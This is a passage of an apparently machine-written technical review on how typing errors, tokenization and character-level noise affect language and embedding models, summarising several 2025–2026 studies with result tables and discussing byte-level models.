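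In the t0 test, pretrained forecasters' errors rose far less, by no more than 56 percent on average even with three-quarters of the history missing. The models and datasets were different, but the forecasters could also see which readings were missing. A check that flags readings far outside a sensor's normal range could turn many of the TS-Fault corruptions into marked gaps like these. However, it would miss a thermometer stuck at a normal value such as 21 degrees, and in a real emergency it would discard the extreme readings that matter most.

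## Typing errors and tokenization in text models

Most language models process text as tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a learned vector for each one. A single mistyped letter can therefore give the model several wrong tokens, whereas a faulty sensor reading gives a forecaster one wrong number.

### How one typo becomes three tokens

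Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single characters or bytes, merges the pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as single tokens and rare ones as several pieces. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, show what happens when a typist swaps the last two letters of "doctor":

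| Tokenizer | doctor | doctro |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do, ct, ro |
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct, ro |
| mBERT | doctor | doc, tro |
| ByT5 | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |

The Llama-3.2 tokenizer splits the misspelled "doctor" into three fragments that also occur in unrelated words, so the model receives vectors for those fragments instead of the one it learned for the whole word. In the artificial sequences of Cui and colleagues, by contrast, each error replaced one correct symbol with one wrong symbol. ByT5 reads bytes, the units in which computers store text, so four of the word's six tokens stay the same.

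Dropping the whole word changes the token sequence less than the typo does. It deletes one Llama token, while the typo replaces one token and inserts two more. But the deletion also removes the word's meaning, which a model may still recover from the fragments of the misspelled word.

A typo can make a model answer incorrectly even when it doesn't split a word into more tokens. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of their 14 models got it wrong, although both words exist as single tokens.

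### Dropped words and random letters

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (August 2026) compared how models decline when words are dropped and when characters are replaced with random ones. They tested each kind of noise at 13 rates from 0 to 50 percent on nine sentence-embedding models, which turn similar sentences into similar vectors, and 18 language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

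They scored the embedding models by how well the similarity of two vectors agreed with human ratings of the sentences, and fitted each damage curve with

ρ(ε) / ρ(0) = A e^(−kε) + (1 − A)

where ε is the noise rate, ρ(ε) the score at that rate and k the speed of the decline. The fitted A was close to 1 for all nine models, so k alone describes their curves. For the language models, they measured how much the predicted probabilities of the next token changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 for identical predictions and about 0.69 for predictions that do not overlap at all.

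| | Words dropped | Characters replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of decline k, embedding models | 1.41 to 1.57 | 5.68 to 8.70 |
| Score kept at 10% noise, embedding models | 87–89% | 51–63% |
| Spread between curves, embedding models | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| Spread between curves, language models | 2.0% | 4.8% |

The spread is the standard deviation across models divided by their mean. The curves nearly coincide under word noise, perhaps because dropping a word removes the same information for every model, whatever its vocabulary.

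Tao and colleagues attribute the separation under character noise to tokenization. At a noise rate of 10 percent, replacing characters changed the token sequence 6 to 10 times as much as dropping words. Fragmentation explains only part of this difference. A single character edit changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 for a dropped word. Character noise also affects more words. If 10 percent of characters are wrong, about 41 percent of five-letter words contain an error, whereas 10 percent word dropout affects only 10 percent of words.

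Tao and colleagues compared CANINE, a model that reads characters, with three models that read subwords (words and parts of words), training all four in the same way. At 10 percent character noise, CANINE kept 70 percent of its score on clean text, while the others kept 49 to 55 percent. All four coped about equally well with dropped words.

Tokenizers explain less of the variation among the language models. The seven Qwen2.5 models share a tokenizer, yet their divergence at 10 percent character noise ranged from 0.27 to 0.36, which is almost as wide a range as the 0.24 to 0.36 for all 18 models. The predictions of the two largest Qwen2.5 models changed the most.

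### Eight encoders before and after contrastive training

To find out why the word-noise curves coincide, Tao and colleagues took eight encoders, including BERT, XLNet and the encoder of T5, that differed in architecture and original training. At first their responses to dropped words were scattered, with k between 2.1 and 9.7. The researchers then trained all eight on the same 50,000 pairs of related sentences with a contrastive objective, whose usual form is

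loss = −log( e^(s(a, b)/τ) / Σ_j e^(s(a, b_j)/τ) )

Here s is the similarity of two sentence vectors, b is the sentence that belongs with a, and the sum runs over b and the unrelated sentences in the batch. The constant τ, set to 0.05, controls how sharply the loss separates b from the unrelated sentences. Training lowers the loss by moving related sentences together and unrelated ones apart.

After 5,000 steps, all eight encoders had a k between 1.41 and 1.57, the same range as the nine embedding models. The spread between their curves fell from 14.3 to 2.8 percent under word noise, but only from 29.7 to 13.0 percent under character noise.

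Tao and colleagues attribute the encoders' convergence to the training objective because their architectures stayed different. This is good evidence that architecture did not cause the original scatter on its own. But the encoders also shared their new training data, and separating the effect of the data from that of the objective would require a control that used the same sentence pairs with another objective. The original training also had not taught these encoders to produce useful sentence vectors, so some of the early scatter may reflect poor vectors instead of different responses to noise.

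E5-Mistral is hard to fit into this explanation. It stayed off the common curve, and Tao and colleagues count it among the models that never received the contrastive objective, but in their own list of models they describe its training as contrastive. If the list is right, the contrastive objective is not always enough to bring a model onto the curve.

### Fourteen tokenizers under keyboard, scanning and spacing errors

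Altıntaş and colleagues tried to isolate the tokenizer's effect by training 14 models with different existing tokenizers but the same architecture, data sources and number of training steps. Tokens that appear in several vocabularies also start with the same vectors. They tested the models on easy multiple-choice questions in five languages, which native speakers corrupted by hand. The table shows the loss in accuracy as a share of clean accuracy for some of the tokenizers. The columns are for English except where marked, and the Chinese test uses Pinyin, which is Chinese written in Latin letters. The last column averages 13 noise tests across the five languages.

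| Tokenizer | Keyboard errors | Scanning errors | Spaces removed | Spaces removed, Pinyin | Typos | All noise tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 5% | 12% | 14% | 55% | 20% | 18% |
| TokenMonster | 22% | 10% | 13% | 58% | 8% | 18% |
| ByT5 | 19% | 18% | 18% | 43% | 17% | 18% |
| GPT-2 | 20% | 15% | 16% | 50% | 18% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2 | 12% | 10% | 20% | 56% | 8% | 22% |
| Aya | 15% | 17% | 21% | 52% | 10% | 25% |
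| Average of all 14 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 53% | 15% | 22% |

No tokenizer did best in every case. ByT5's low overall loss comes from languages other than English. On scanning errors in Chinese, for example, it lost 11 percent, compared with an average of 24 percent. It was no better than average on English keyboard, scanning or spacing errors. The English results rest on only about 28 questions for each kind of corruption, so one more wrong answer lowers accuracy by three or four percentage points.

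Averaged across all kinds of corruption, including grammar mistakes and decorative lettering, TokenMonster lost the smallest share of its accuracy, 17 percent. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it does well because it gives a word much the same tokens with or without a capital letter or a preceding space. But TokenMonster also had the lowest accuracy on clean text, 76 percent. Qwen-3 started at 88 percent and lost 26 percent of that, so by these averages it would still be slightly ahead after corruption, at roughly 65 percent against 63.

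### How well TokSuite isolates the tokenizer

The 14 models are much more alike than any set of commercial models, but they differ in more than one respect. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens, but a token covers more text in some vocabularies than in others, so ByT5 was trained on 100 gigabytes of text and XGLM on 477. Larger vocabularies also need more parameters to store their token vectors. Existing tokenizers differ in vocabulary size, merging method and treatment of spaces and accents at once, so the comparison cannot show which of these features matters.

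As a check, Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the models on identical text. Average losses were 23 to 25 percent, compared with 22 to 26 percent before, and they conclude that the amount of text does not explain robustness. But Comma, which had the smallest loss of the four before retraining, had a middling one afterward. The check also left out ByT5 and TokenMonster, the tokenizers whose models were trained on the least text.

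They also conclude that the tokenizer matters more than model size, which holds for most of their tests but not for typing errors. With the Llama-3.2 tokenizer, the average loss on noisy English was 20 percent with 300 million parameters, 15 percent with 1 billion and 9 percent with 7 billion. That range is at least as wide as the range across all 14 tokenizers at 1 billion parameters, which was 10 to 19 percent.

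### Real typing errors from Wikipedia

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, tested models on spelling mistakes made by people. They searched Wikipedia's edit histories for words that editors had replaced with a word that differed by one character, and collected more than 50,000 such pairs in six languages. They trained nine models on clean examples of three tasks, then put the misspellings into the test texts, changing up to a fifth of the words and no more than four per text.

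The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another, to identify the purpose of a request, and to find names in a text. The name task used artificial keyboard errors instead of the Wikipedia list because the list contained few misspelled names. The table gives the drop in score in percentage points.

| Model | Parameters | Average drop, all tasks | Drop on sentence inference |
|---|---|---|---|
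| mBERT | 0.18 billion | 3.58 | 6.47 |
| XLM-R | 0.28 billion | 3.29 | 6.12 |
| mT5 | 0.3 billion | 2.47 | 4.48 |
| mT5 | 0.58 billion | 2.95 | 5.87 |
| mT5 | 1.2 billion | 2.76 | 5.48 |
| mT5 | 3.7 billion | 2.64 | 5.14 |
| Falcon | 7 billion | 3.67 | 5.70 |
| BLOOM | 7 billion | 4.27 | 5.38 |
| mT5 | 13 billion | 2.27 | 4.37 |

Falcon and BLOOM lost more on average than much smaller models, so size was not the only factor. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues suggest that mT5 benefited from far more training text and a different training task, but they did not test either explanation. BLOOM's poor average comes mostly from the names task, where the artificial errors lowered its score by 8.3 points. Falcon and BLOOM were also tested in fewer languages than the other models.

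On sentence inference, which used the real typos, the drop in accuracy shrank steadily as mT5 grew from 0.58 billion to 13 billion parameters. The smallest mT5 did not follow this trend, probably because its accuracy on clean text was already low, at 69 percent, compared with 79 to 87 percent for the other mT5 models. All nine models lost less than one point on identifying requests.

### Training on misspelled text

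Training on corrupted text makes models more tolerant of it, as noisy training does for other faults, but it can lower accuracy on clean text. Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models to classify news stories and film reviews, with and without random character errors in the training text. Each table cell gives accuracy after clean training, then after noisy training.

| Model and task | Clean test | 10% of characters wrong | 30% of characters wrong |
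|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, news | 67% → 68% | 67% → 69% | 46% → 59% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, reviews | 90% → 87% | 79% → 77% | 57% → 62% |
| 7 billion parameters, news | 76% → 72% | 76% → 73% | 61% → 66% |
| 7 billion parameters, reviews | 91% → 91% | 83% → 88% | 55% → 74% |

Accuracy on clean text fell by three or four points in two of the four cases, although Tao and colleagues describe it as preserved. In those two cases, noisy training also did worse at 10 percent noise. It improved accuracy at 30 percent noise, but few people make that many typing errors.

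Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found a similar drawback when they trained BLOOM to find names in noisy text. In English, the gap between its clean and noisy scores narrowed from 6.1 to 3.4 points, but mostly because the clean score fell by 2.2 points. The noisy score rose by only 0.5 points.

Two other experiments indicate that unfamiliar tokens cause much of the trouble. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) trained a small BERT entirely on text in which the inner letters of every word were in alphabetical order, so that "people" became "pelope". The model could learn the meaning of "pelope" as it would for any other token. The model averaged 0.709 on a set of language tests, against 0.712 for one trained on normal text, although it needed four times as many training steps. Real typos are harder to learn because each word has many possible misspellings, most of them rare.

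*Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested language models on correctly spelled text split into single characters. Models trained only to predict text could not continue it sensibly, but they could after further training on examples of instructions and answers, with the same tokenizer.

### Reading bytes or characters directly

Models that read bytes avoid fragmentation, and most comparisons find them more robust to character noise, though often by a small margin. Several of these comparisons use HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the right ending for a passage from four options. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports that a byte model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 39.7 percent on text in capitals, compared with 29.6 percent for Llama 3.2. Capital letters change nearly every subword token but leave the spelling intact, so this comparison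 favors byte models.

The other tests are weak evidence because the scores are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. A smaller byte model in the same work scored 28.0 percent with characters deleted and 27.8 percent with random capitals. In *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), a new byte-level design averaged 29.0 percent over clean and corrupted text, compared with 27.7 percent for an ordinary transformer.

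Byte models have better access to spelling than subword models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained matched byte and subword models and tested them on manipulating the letters of words. At 3 billion parameters, the byte model scored 99.9 percent and the subword model 80.8 percent. The researchers did not test misspelled input.

The main drawback of byte models is that their sequences are longer. A typical subword covers about four bytes, so a byte model processes about four times as many positions for the same text, and full attention needs about 16 times as many comparisons between positions. The byte models of Wang, Luo and colleagues predicted text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword models trained with the same amount of computation.

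Some designs reduce the computation byte models need by grouping bytes into chunks inside the network. A small network processes every byte and determines where each chunk ends, and a larger one processes only the chunks. In *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), models of this kind predicted text much better than byte models without chunks that used the same data and computation, and the best of them matched or beat a subword transformer.
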